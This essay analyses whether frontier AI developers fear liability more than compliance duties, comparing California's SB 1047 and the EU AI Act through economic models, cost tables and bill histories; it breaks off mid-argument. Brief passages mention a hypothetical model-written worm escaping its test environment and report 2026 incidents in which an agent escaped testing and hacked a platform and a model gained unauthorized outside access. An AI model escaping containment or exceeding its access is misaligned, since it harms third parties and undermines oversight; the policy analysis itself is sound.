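# Liability and compliance duties as causes of industry opposition to frontier AI bills

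## How does a liability rule differ from a compliance duty?

Since the early 2020s, legislators in the United States and Europe have tried to regulate frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Statutes usually define them by the computing power or money used to train them. California's bill SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act both put duties on the developer, the company that trains the model, as distinct from those who adapt, deploy or use it. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers answer in court for unreasonable risks of catastrophe. The AI Act, which is in force, requires them to document, evaluate and report. Much of the AI industry fought SB 1047 hard, and the common explanation is that companies fear liability more than paperwork. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "liability" means, and people on both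 sides of the debate used the word loosely.

A liability rule makes a party pay if a court finds it responsible for harm or for an unreasonable risk of harm. A compliance duty requires a party to take specified steps, such as running tests or filing reports, whether or not harm occurs.

Each definition combines three choices that a legislature can make separately. The first is the standard, since the law can require open-ended care ("act reasonably") or a specific step ("test the model before release"). The second is timing, since the law can apply before any harm or only afterwards. The third is the enforcer, who may be an injured person, a regulator, or an attorney general, a state's chief lawyer, who can sue on the public's behalf. In a lawsuit after a car crash, the victim sues over harm that has already happened, and the court applies an open-ended standard. A speed limit sets a specific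 number, and police can check whether drivers are obeying it at any time.

Many laws mix the two. American employers, for example, have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized serious hazards. That standard is nearly as open-ended as the one courts apply in liability suits, but government inspectors enforce it and can fine an employer before anyone is injured. A company that objects to "liability" in an AI bill might therefore be objecting to vague wording, to penalties without harm, or to suits by victims, and each objection would call for a different amendment.

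### Negligence

The main liability rule in American law is negligence, under which an injurer owes damages only if it failed to take the precautions a reasonable party would take in the circumstances. Under strict liability, the injurer pays however careful it was. Courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives (Shavell, *Liability for Accidents*, 2008).

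A negligence claim requires a duty, a breach of it, causation and damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) uses a hypothetical case to show how these would apply to a developer. Researchers testing a powerful new model prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and causes serious property damage.

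The developer's duty to the machines' owners is easy to establish, because everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The dispute would be over breach, which depends on whether the containment was good enough. To decide that, a court would look at precedent, expert opinion and what other companies do. If the developer had broken a safety statute meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court would often treat that as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. But obeying the statute would not usually clear the developer unless the legislature had said it should.

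To prove causation, the owners must trace their losses to the developer's failure. That may be feasible for an escaped worm. It is much harder when a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, because the victim may never learn that AI was involved. A court may also decide that the criminal's act was unforeseeable and so breaks the chain of causation.

The last element of a negligence claim is damage. American courts recognize no such claim without actual harm, so nobody can sue if the worm never leaves the test machine, however sloppy the containment was. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, treats this as the basic difference between negligence and regulation, because regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not harm has happened, while courts check care only after it has.

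### Shavell's comparison

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) sets out the standard economic framework for choosing between a liability rule and a compliance duty. The framework rests on four considerations: whether the firm or the state knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

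Liability rules and compliance duties differ in whose knowledge determines how much care a firm takes. In the formal model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the regulator cannot observe how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard, suited to the average. Safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. A firm that faces liability can instead fit its care to what it knows about its own risk. This looks like a strong point in favor of liability for frontier AI, where developers know far more about their models than any agency does. However, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that the prospect of suits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, which society depends largely on them to find. That objection seems right, and liability's advantage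 smaller, to the extent that a company's own test results can become evidence against it.

The next two considerations favor regulation. A firm cannot pay out more than it has, so beyond that point extra harm costs it nothing. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. And a firm that victims may never identify, or never manage to sue, can discount the threat further. In Shavell's 1983 model the bill that a firm expects is

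*p* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *p* is the probability of an accident, *q* the chance of a suit if one happens, *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. If either *q* or *y* is low enough, liability adds nothing to regulation.

Liability is cheaper to administer than a compliance duty. Shavell (2012) gives the example of a restaurant where a $2,000 sprinkler system would cut the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire would do $100,000 of harm. Under a negligence rule, the restaurant installs the sprinklers because it would otherwise expect to pay $4,000 in damages. A court then examines its conduct only if there is a fire anyway, so if each examination costs $500, the expected cost of enforcement is 1% of that, or $5. Inspecting every restaurant would cost $500 each. Random inspections are cheaper, but they must reach at least 2% of restaurants to make the sprinklers worth buying (assuming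 the same $100,000 penalty), which costs $10 per restaurant. The negligence rule costs less because skipping the sprinklers itself raises the chance of an examination, from 1% to 4%. This assumes that the restaurant can pay $100,000 in damages.

Shavell concludes that using both liability and regulation is often best. Liability pushes the more dangerous firms beyond the regulatory minimum, so the regulator can set that minimum lower. For frontier AI, the dispute is over which should be the main tool. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, partly because damages cannot deter harms that exceed what the company can pay. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main tool because it addresses the core policy problem directly. For the largest harms, the case for regulation is easier to defend,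 since the judgment-proof problem grows with the size of the catastrophe.

### What each would cost a developer

Suppose a compliance duty is certain to cost a developer $5 million a year. Suppose also that the developer's model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion harm, and that the developer would always have to pay for it. The expected cost of liability is $10 billion divided by 10,000, or $1 million a year, which is a fifth of the cost of compliance.

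The table varies the probability tenfold in each direction, then limits the loss to assets of $2 billion.

| Yearly chance of the harm | Expected liability, full $10 billion | Expected liability, assets of $2 billion | Compliance duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $200,000 | $5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $2 million | $5 million |

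For a developer that could pay in full, liability becomes more expensive than compliance once the yearly chance of harm passes 1 in 2,000. With the cap, the chance has to pass 1 in 400, which is outside the table's range. If only half of such harms led to a suit, every liability figure would halve again.

The bottom row also shows why economists worry about judgment-proof firms. Society's expected loss there is $10 million a year, so $5 million of precautions would be worth buying if they removed more than half of the risk. The capped developer expects to lose only $2 million, so it would rather not buy them.

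These figures overstate the burden of a negligence rule. If a court regarded the same $5 million of precautions as reasonable care, the developer could take them and owe no damages. It could also skip them whenever it expected to pay less than $5 million in damages. If the court made no mistakes, a negligence rule would therefore never cost the developer more than the compliance duty, and it would often cost less.

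Loud opposition to liability needs explaining, especially from a company that thinks catastrophic AI risk is far-fetched. LawAI, a legal research institute, counts it as an advantage that liability can work despite widespread disagreement about how likely and how severe the risks are. This may be because each developer acts on its own estimate, so the legislature doesn't have to settle on one. By the same logic, a developer that puts the odds of a catastrophe at one in a million should expect liability for it to cost almost nothing.

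### Why a company might fear liability anyway

Part of the answer is that not every developer is judgment-proof. A $2 billion cap on payment fits a start-up, but Google or Meta could pay $10 billion, so the full-payment column applies to companies of that size. If expected damages alone explained the opposition, the richest developers would object most and the small ones would hardly care.

Uncertainty about the courts probably matters more. The claim that a careful firm owes nothing assumes that judges can tell what care was reasonable and whether the firm took it. Shavell's 2008 survey notes that errors on either question can lead firms to take excessive care to lower the risk of a mistaken verdict. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that court errors also make litigation unpredictable, and that this risk discourages firms from entering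 a market or innovating. They propose setting safety standards in advance and, in some situations, letting compliance rule out tort liability. Shavell (2012) opposes ruling out liability, on the ground that a regulator cannot economically examine as many aspects of a firm's conduct as a court can. An AI developer that shares Schwartzstein and Shleifer's view has good reason to prefer a bill with a costly checklist to one with an open-ended duty, since there is little case law on general-purpose models to show what "reasonable" would require.

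Insurance only imperfectly turns an unpredictable loss into a steady premium. Shavell (2005), an earlier survey also titled *Liability for Accidents*, explains that insurers that can observe a firm's care will offer full coverage and charge according to the risk. When insurers cannot observe care, full coverage would weaken the firm's incentive to be careful, so firms typically end up with partial coverage and bear the rest of the loss themselves. A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to insure against losses it could never pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists judgment-proofness among the distortions that matter in judging whether insurance reduces harm, with frontier AI as the test case.

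Litigation is also expensive in itself. Estimates that Shavell cites put the administrative cost of the liability system at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. *Economics of Tort Liability and Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* treats a suit as costly even for a fully insured firm, because it takes up employees' time and company resources and damages the firm's reputation. No asset cap protects a solvent firm from these costs. But they explain strong opposition only if suits are fairly frequent. A suit that cost $20 million to fight would have to occur once every four years to match the annual compliance cost of $5 million, and billion-dollar catastrophes will not happen that often. Suits could be more frequent if the law also covered smaller harms, or if a public official could sue before any harm had happened. In the second case, the company would really be objecting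 to when it can be sued and by whom, so it would be misleading to describe the objection as one to "liability".

The explanation is least certain for investors. The arithmetic above equates a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $2 billion with a $200,000 expense. An investor with stakes in a hundred companies can think that way, but a founder whose whole fortune is in one company probably can't. The cap doesn't protect that founder, because a loss large enough to reach it would destroy the company. Such people would plausibly pay far more than $200,000 a year to avoid the risk, though how much more is a guess.

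### The two laws in brief

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The bill combined a duty of reasonable care with listed safety steps and let the attorney general sue, so it was never a pure liability rule. The Assembly passed the final version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate approved it 30–9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

The EU's AI Act consists mostly of compliance duties, which public authorities enforce with fines. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on August 1, 2024, four weeks before the Californian votes. The duties for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, began to apply on August 2, 2025, a few weeks after the publication of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show they comply. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission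 could fine developers for breaching these duties.

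## What would SB 1047 have required?

*Bill Texts* (2024), from the legislation-tracking site LegiScan, lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September 2024, so an objection to one version may not apply to another. The enrolled version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is the final text that both chambers passed and sent to the governor. Most of its duties applied to developers of "covered models".

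### Models and harms

A covered model was one whose training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The developer made its own reasonable estimate of the cost, using average cloud prices at the start of training. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The bill was aimed at the next generation of models, since the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

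From 2027 a state agency could change the thresholds for computing operations, but the dollar figures would only rise with inflation. If the price of 10^26 operations fell to $90 million, the bill would no longer cover a model of that size, however dangerous it was. The committee acknowledged that the legislature might then have to lower the dollar threshold.

The duties were about preventing "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative of one caused or "materially enabled" it:

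- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
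- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A $50 million fraud would not have counted as a critical harm under SB 1047. The bill also excluded harms that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, harms involving other software to which the model had not materially contributed, and harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide sympathetic to the bill, expected judges to read the last exclusion as a "but-for" test, which asks whether the attacker could have done the same harm without the model. The bill did not use the words "but-for" and left "materially enabled" undefined.

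### Before training

SB 1047 would have required developers to take several steps before training a covered model, including putting in place reasonable cybersecurity, appropriate to the model's risks, to prevent theft, misuse and unsafe modification. The bill specifically mentioned "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers of the kind governments employ.

A developer would also have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, stopping training and every copy or derivative of the model under its control. Copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would not count once they were on other people's machines. The bill did not specify a shutdown method, but it required developers to consider whether switching a model off might disrupt critical infrastructure.

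The longest requirement was a written safety and security protocol. The developer had to set out protections that, if it carried them out successfully, would satisfy its duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to include:

- a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, including after someone modified them;
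- the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown;
- requirements specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following them;
- the procedure for changing the protocol.

SB 1047 would have required senior staff to make sure that the company followed its safety and security protocol as written. The company would have had to review the protocol every year, publish a copy, and send that copy to the attorney general, who could have demanded the full text. Redactions would have been allowed only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. After a material change, the company would have had 30 days to publish and send a new version. It would have had to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

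Finally, the developer had to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures," which the bill did not list, against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

### Before release

The next group of duties would have applied before a developer released a model publicly or commercially, or used it for anything beyond training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. A company would apparently have had to meet these duties even before using a new model internally, for example to work on its own software.

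The developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model.

The bill would also have barred a developer from using or releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Neither this ban nor the safeguards duty had an exception for derivatives outside the developer's control. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore have had to consider copies held by others before release, even though it could ignore them when planning a shutdown.

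The definition of a derivative seems to have contained a drafting error. It included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *at a cost of more than $10 million*. Read literally, this leaves out a copy fine-tuned for $1,000, although cheap tampering is an obvious way to remove a model's safeguards. The June version had no dollar figure in that clause. A court might well have read the definition to include such copies, since the bill was meant to be interpreted liberally to serve its purposes.

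### After release

SB 1047 would have required the developer to reevaluate its procedures and safeguards each year. From January 1, 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor annually to check its compliance with all these duties. The auditor would describe any violations and assess the company's internal controls, and the developer would publish a redacted report.

The bill would have required developers to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first release or other covered use, and then every year while the model remained in use or available. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign it. The statement had to assess the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would be insufficient to prevent them.

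The deadline for reporting safety incidents would have been much shorter. A developer would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of an incident, or of facts that made it reasonable to believe one had occurred. Incidents could include theft of model parameters, failure of technical controls, unauthorized use to cause critical harm, or a model acting on its own without a user's request. The event also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so a chatbot's ordinary misbehavior would not have triggered a report.

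### Whistleblowers and cloud operators

SB 1047 would have barred developers and their contractors from preventing employees from reporting violations to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, or retaliating against those who did. Employees could also have reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm when nobody had broken any law, even if the model was too small to be a covered model. "Employees" included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Each developer would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

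The bill would also have imposed duties on anyone operating a large computing cluster, defined partly by a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of the minimum size would need about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to collect identity and payment details and assess whether the customer meant to train one. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using.

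### How the text changed

The table tracks five contested items. The April column describes the California Legislature's April 8 text, except where it gives another date. The June column describes the text the Assembly privacy committee proposed on June 18, and the last column describes the Legislature's final amendments of August 22.

| | February 7 | April 8 | June 18 | August 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
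| Determination before training | Mandatory | Mandatory, with relief for good-faith errors; optional from April 16 | Abolished | None |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against hazardous capabilities or critical harms | Same | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Certificate under penalty of perjury | For a positive safety determination | Same | For compliance, after first release and annually | None; a senior officer signs a statement |
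| Frontier Model Division | New office in the Department of Technology | Same | In the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | None; a nine-member board approves the agency's rules |
| When the attorney general could seek penalties for breaches of the safety duties | After any violation | Same | Same | Only if the violation caused death, injury, property harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety |

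The February text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), worked quite differently from the final bill. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, it had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A hazardous capability was one that would make a critical harm significantly easier to cause. One way to qualify was to show that the planned model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly lacked such capabilities.

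A developer that made the determination would have certified it under penalty of perjury and escaped most of the other duties. A developer that could not make it would have had to adopt a protocol and safeguards, and could not have started training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Opponents attacked the determination because it required developers to judge a model that did not yet exist.

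The legislature weakened this requirement in stages. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), by March 20 the bill excused good-faith errors if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. The California Legislature's April 16 text renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made claiming it optional. The June text removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have the same duties. It also removed the ban on training at unreasonable risk, leaving only the ban on use and release.

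Some amendments made the bill stricter. The February version required a developer only to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly committee worried that this wording might require only an effort to avoid such a release, and replaced it with a flat prohibition. The February version also made third-party audits optional. The June version required a certificate from an accredited auditor before release, starting in 2028. The final bill changed the start of audits to 2026, two years earlier, but no longer required a certificate for release.

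Other changes reduced the state's control over the details. The February bill required developers without a positive determination to "implement all covered guidance", which included official guidance, industry best practices and applicable safety standards. The final bill required developers only to consider such material. The legislature also dropped a duty, still in the bill in June, to publish a uniform price schedule for access to covered models.

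### Liability or compliance?

The next table sorts the duties by their wording. A duty is liability-like if finding a violation would require a court to decide what was reasonable, and compliance-like if the bill specified a step to take.

| Stage | Liability-like | Compliance-like |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Reasonable cybersecurity; reasonable care to take other appropriate measures | Shutdown capability; written protocol; following the protocol; keeping a copy; annual review; publication |
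| Before release | Reasonable care over safeguards; reasonable care over tracing harms; ban on use or release at unreasonable risk | Assessment of the model; test records |
| After release | None | Annual reevaluation; annual audit; first statement of compliance; annual statements; incident reports |
| Throughout | None | Considering official guidance and best practices; whistleblower protections |
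| Cloud operators | None | Customer checks; records; shutdown capability |

Excluding the whistleblower and cloud rules, 14 of the developer's 19 duties are compliance-like. The count does not reflect how burdensome each duty is, and keeping a copy of a document is trivial compared with a ban on releasing a model. Some classifications are also debatable. The cybersecurity duty names a specific step but attaches an open-ended standard to it. The same is partly true of the protocol, because a court could judge its contents only by asking what reasonable care required. But most of the bill clearly consisted of compliance duties, and a company could have hated the audits or the publication rules without minding the duty of care. Opposition to SB 1047 therefore cannot, by itself, show that companies fear liability more than compliance duties.

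The two kinds of duty were also connected. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so doing well on them would have helped a developer in court but not guaranteed that it won.

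SB 1047 would also have barred developers from using contracts to shift their liability under the bill to customers. A court could have made affiliated companies pay jointly if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability, and this would frustrate recovery. That addressed the version of the judgment-proof problem in which a rich parent company puts a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets, but not the one in which a start-up is too small to pay.

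SB 1047's enforcement rules also combined compliance duties with liability for harm. A developer that failed to publish its protocol would have broken a compliance duty, but would have owed a civil penalty only if the failure caused harm or an imminent threat. The attorney general could have sought an injunction, a court order to act or to stop, without showing either. The February text reversed these conditions, allowing penalties without harm but requiring harm or an imminent threat for an injunction.

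## What does the EU AI Act require of frontier developers?

The AI Act sets out its main duties for frontier developers in two short articles. Article 53 covers all general-purpose AI models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and mostly requires paperwork. Article 55 adds safety duties for the most capable of these models, which are classed as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Neither article gives much detail on how to comply, so most of that comes from the voluntary Code of Practice.

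The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Steptoe's legal guide *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Unlike SB 1047, the Act has no training cost test. Its compute threshold was close to the level of the most advanced models in mid-2024, while SB 1047's was a generation ahead of them.

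The Act applies to models that a developer places on the EU market. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Act is therefore much less clear than SB 1047 about whether a company has any duties when it uses an unreleased model internally.

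### Documentation and copyright

The official text, the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a developer to:

- keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
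- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting rights holders' opt-outs;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using an official template.

The first two duties do not apply to open-weight models released under a free and open-source license, unless they pose systemic risk. The exemption therefore does not help frontier developers.

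The copyright and training-data duties have no counterpart in SB 1047, which dealt only with catastrophes. They make it harder to compare how strongly companies opposed the AI Act and SB 1047, because a developer could object to publishing a summary of its training data without objecting to safety tests.

### Evaluation and mitigation

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, reproduced online by RGPD, requires the developer to evaluate its model with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to document adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks that stem from the model's development, report serious incidents without undue delay, and provide adequate cybersecurity.

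"Systemic risk" covers much more than SB 1047's critical harms. The definition shown beside the provision in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes significant effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they could spread at scale. It sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) sets out a procedure for complying with Article 55. A developer that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

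A developer's duties can begin well before release. Under the Act, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which it may know before training is over. A signatory then has four weeks to finalize a safety and security framework, the European counterpart of SB 1047's protocol, and must finish it at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. In the framework, the company sorts risks into tiers, explains which risks it considers acceptable, describes the safeguards each tier would require, and estimates when it will have a model that reaches a higher tier. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

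During development, a signatory runs light, often automated evaluations at points chosen in advance, such as when training compute reaches a given amount. Before release, it must complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

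The developer reports the results to the AI Office in a model report. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organization, the report describes the model and how the company assessed and reduced its risks, and is due before the model goes on the market. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, except when the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. These evaluators test the model, while SB 1047's auditors were to check the company's compliance.

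After release, the signatory monitors the model and reviews its framework at least once a year. It must report each serious incident by a deadline that depends on the harm. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, gives the deadline as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The signatory has ten days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

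SB 1047's 72-hour deadline was stricter than most of the Code's deadlines. It would also often have been triggered earlier in an incident, because most of the Code's reporting categories require actual harm. Theft of a model's parameters is an exception and would have been reportable under both.

### Enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027 (Hill, 2025).

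The Commission alone enforces these rules. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, up to the level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. It is unclear whether the Commission can make much use of these powers, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

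Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, and a start-up with €50 million could in principle owe €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, but it need not find that anyone was harmed. It must first share its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

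Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, 2026. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, links these requests to incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. Its exclusion for research before release may be part of the reason, since at least the OpenAI incident began in a test. However, Article 55 mentions risks from development.

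### The digital omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the "digital omnibus", a package intended to simplify its digital rules. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, did not change Article 53, Article 55, the Commission's powers over models, or the maximum fine. Its delays, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that the Act defines by how a system is used.

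Two of the changes still matter to frontier developers. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice formal legal approval and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The omnibus also states that codes do not create a presumption that signatories comply, although the Commission must take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. A good protocol would have had a similar status in a Californian court, where it would have been "relevant but not conclusive".

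The omnibus also widened the AI Office's authority over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. When it investigates such a product, the office can inspect the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the office can recover its costs when it establishes a breach. These powers cover the product, not the underlying model.

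### Beside SB 1047

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the AI Act. Items marked "Code" bind only signatories, but other developers must still show that they comply with the Act by adequate means.

| | SB 1047 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training duty | Cybersecurity, shutdown capability and a written protocol | None specific to training; notice to the Commission once the developer knows the model will pass 10^25 operations |
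| Release condition | No release or use at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No explicit ban; Code: assess risks and add safeguards until they are acceptable |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down all copies it controls | No required capability; Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Documentation | Published protocol, test records and annual compliance statements | Technical documentation, information for downstream companies and a public training-data summary; Code: framework and model report |
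| Evaluation | Assessment before release; annual outside audit of compliance | State-of-the-art evaluation with adversarial tests; Code: usually outside evaluators too |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; Code: within 2 to 15 days |
| Who may bring a case | California's attorney general, in court | The Commission, which decides the case itself; downstream companies may complain to it |

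The procedures differ more than the last row suggests. The attorney general would have had to persuade a judge, whereas the Commission investigates, decides and imposes the fine, and the developer can go to court afterwards. The right to complain about a model's developer belongs to companies that build AI systems on the model, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Act gives injured people no claim for damages, so they would have to seek them under other laws.

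### Is the AI Act only a compliance law?

Most of the Act's duties require a specific step, but the duty to "mitigate" risk does not, and Article 55 sets no limit on how much risk may remain. Under the Code, the developer must write and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, and its safeguards will often have to be at least state of the art. Someone must still judge whether the criteria were strict enough and the safeguards good enough, which is close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care. The duty to provide "adequate" cybersecurity requires the same kind of judgment.

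By the test used above for SB 1047, two of the eight duties in Articles 53 and 55 (25%) are therefore liability-like, leaving aside the general duty to cooperate with regulators. For SB 1047, five of the 19 developer duties (about 26%) were liability-like. The two shares are this close partly by luck, since both depend on how one divides up the duties. But they do undercut the idea that California wrote open-ended standards while Europe wrote a checklist.

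Besides punishing developers for missing documents, the European Commission can request under Article 93 that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and it can fine those that do not comply. Before requesting mitigation of a systemic risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated grounds for concern, but Article 93 does not repeat that condition for a recall. The July 2026 procedural rules also allow the Commission, in urgent cases, to keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Commission spokesman, asked by a journalist about OpenAI's agents, publicly mentioned recall as an option in extreme cases.

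The AI Act allows penalties earlier than the final version of SB 1047 would have. The Commission can fine a developer for inadequate mitigation before anything has gone wrong, while California's attorney general could have sought penalties for breaches of the safety duties only after harm or an imminent threat. A company that opposed SB 1047 because it feared punishment without harm had at least as much reason to oppose the AI Act.

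The main argument for calling the Act a compliance law is that it caps fines, whereas damages in a liability suit grow with the harm. A fine under Article 101 cannot exceed 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a model caused €10 billion of damage, a developer with €20 billion in turnover would owe at most €600 million under the Act.

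## Why were the pre-training determination and shutdown duty called unworkable?

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that developers could not comply with two of its duties, however much they spent: making a positive safety determination before training and being able to carry out a full shutdown. Both were compliance duties, but opponents often combined complaints about them with complaints about penalties, which are a separate issue.

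### The catch-22

CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, and seven other groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce made the case against the determination in a letter of March 26, 2024. Their argument went like this:

1. A developer must make a positive safety determination before it starts training a covered model.
2. To make one, it must reasonably exclude the possibility that the model has a hazardous capability.
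3. To exclude that possibility, it must test the model, which means training it first.
4. It may not train the model until it has made the determination.
5. So it can never train the model.

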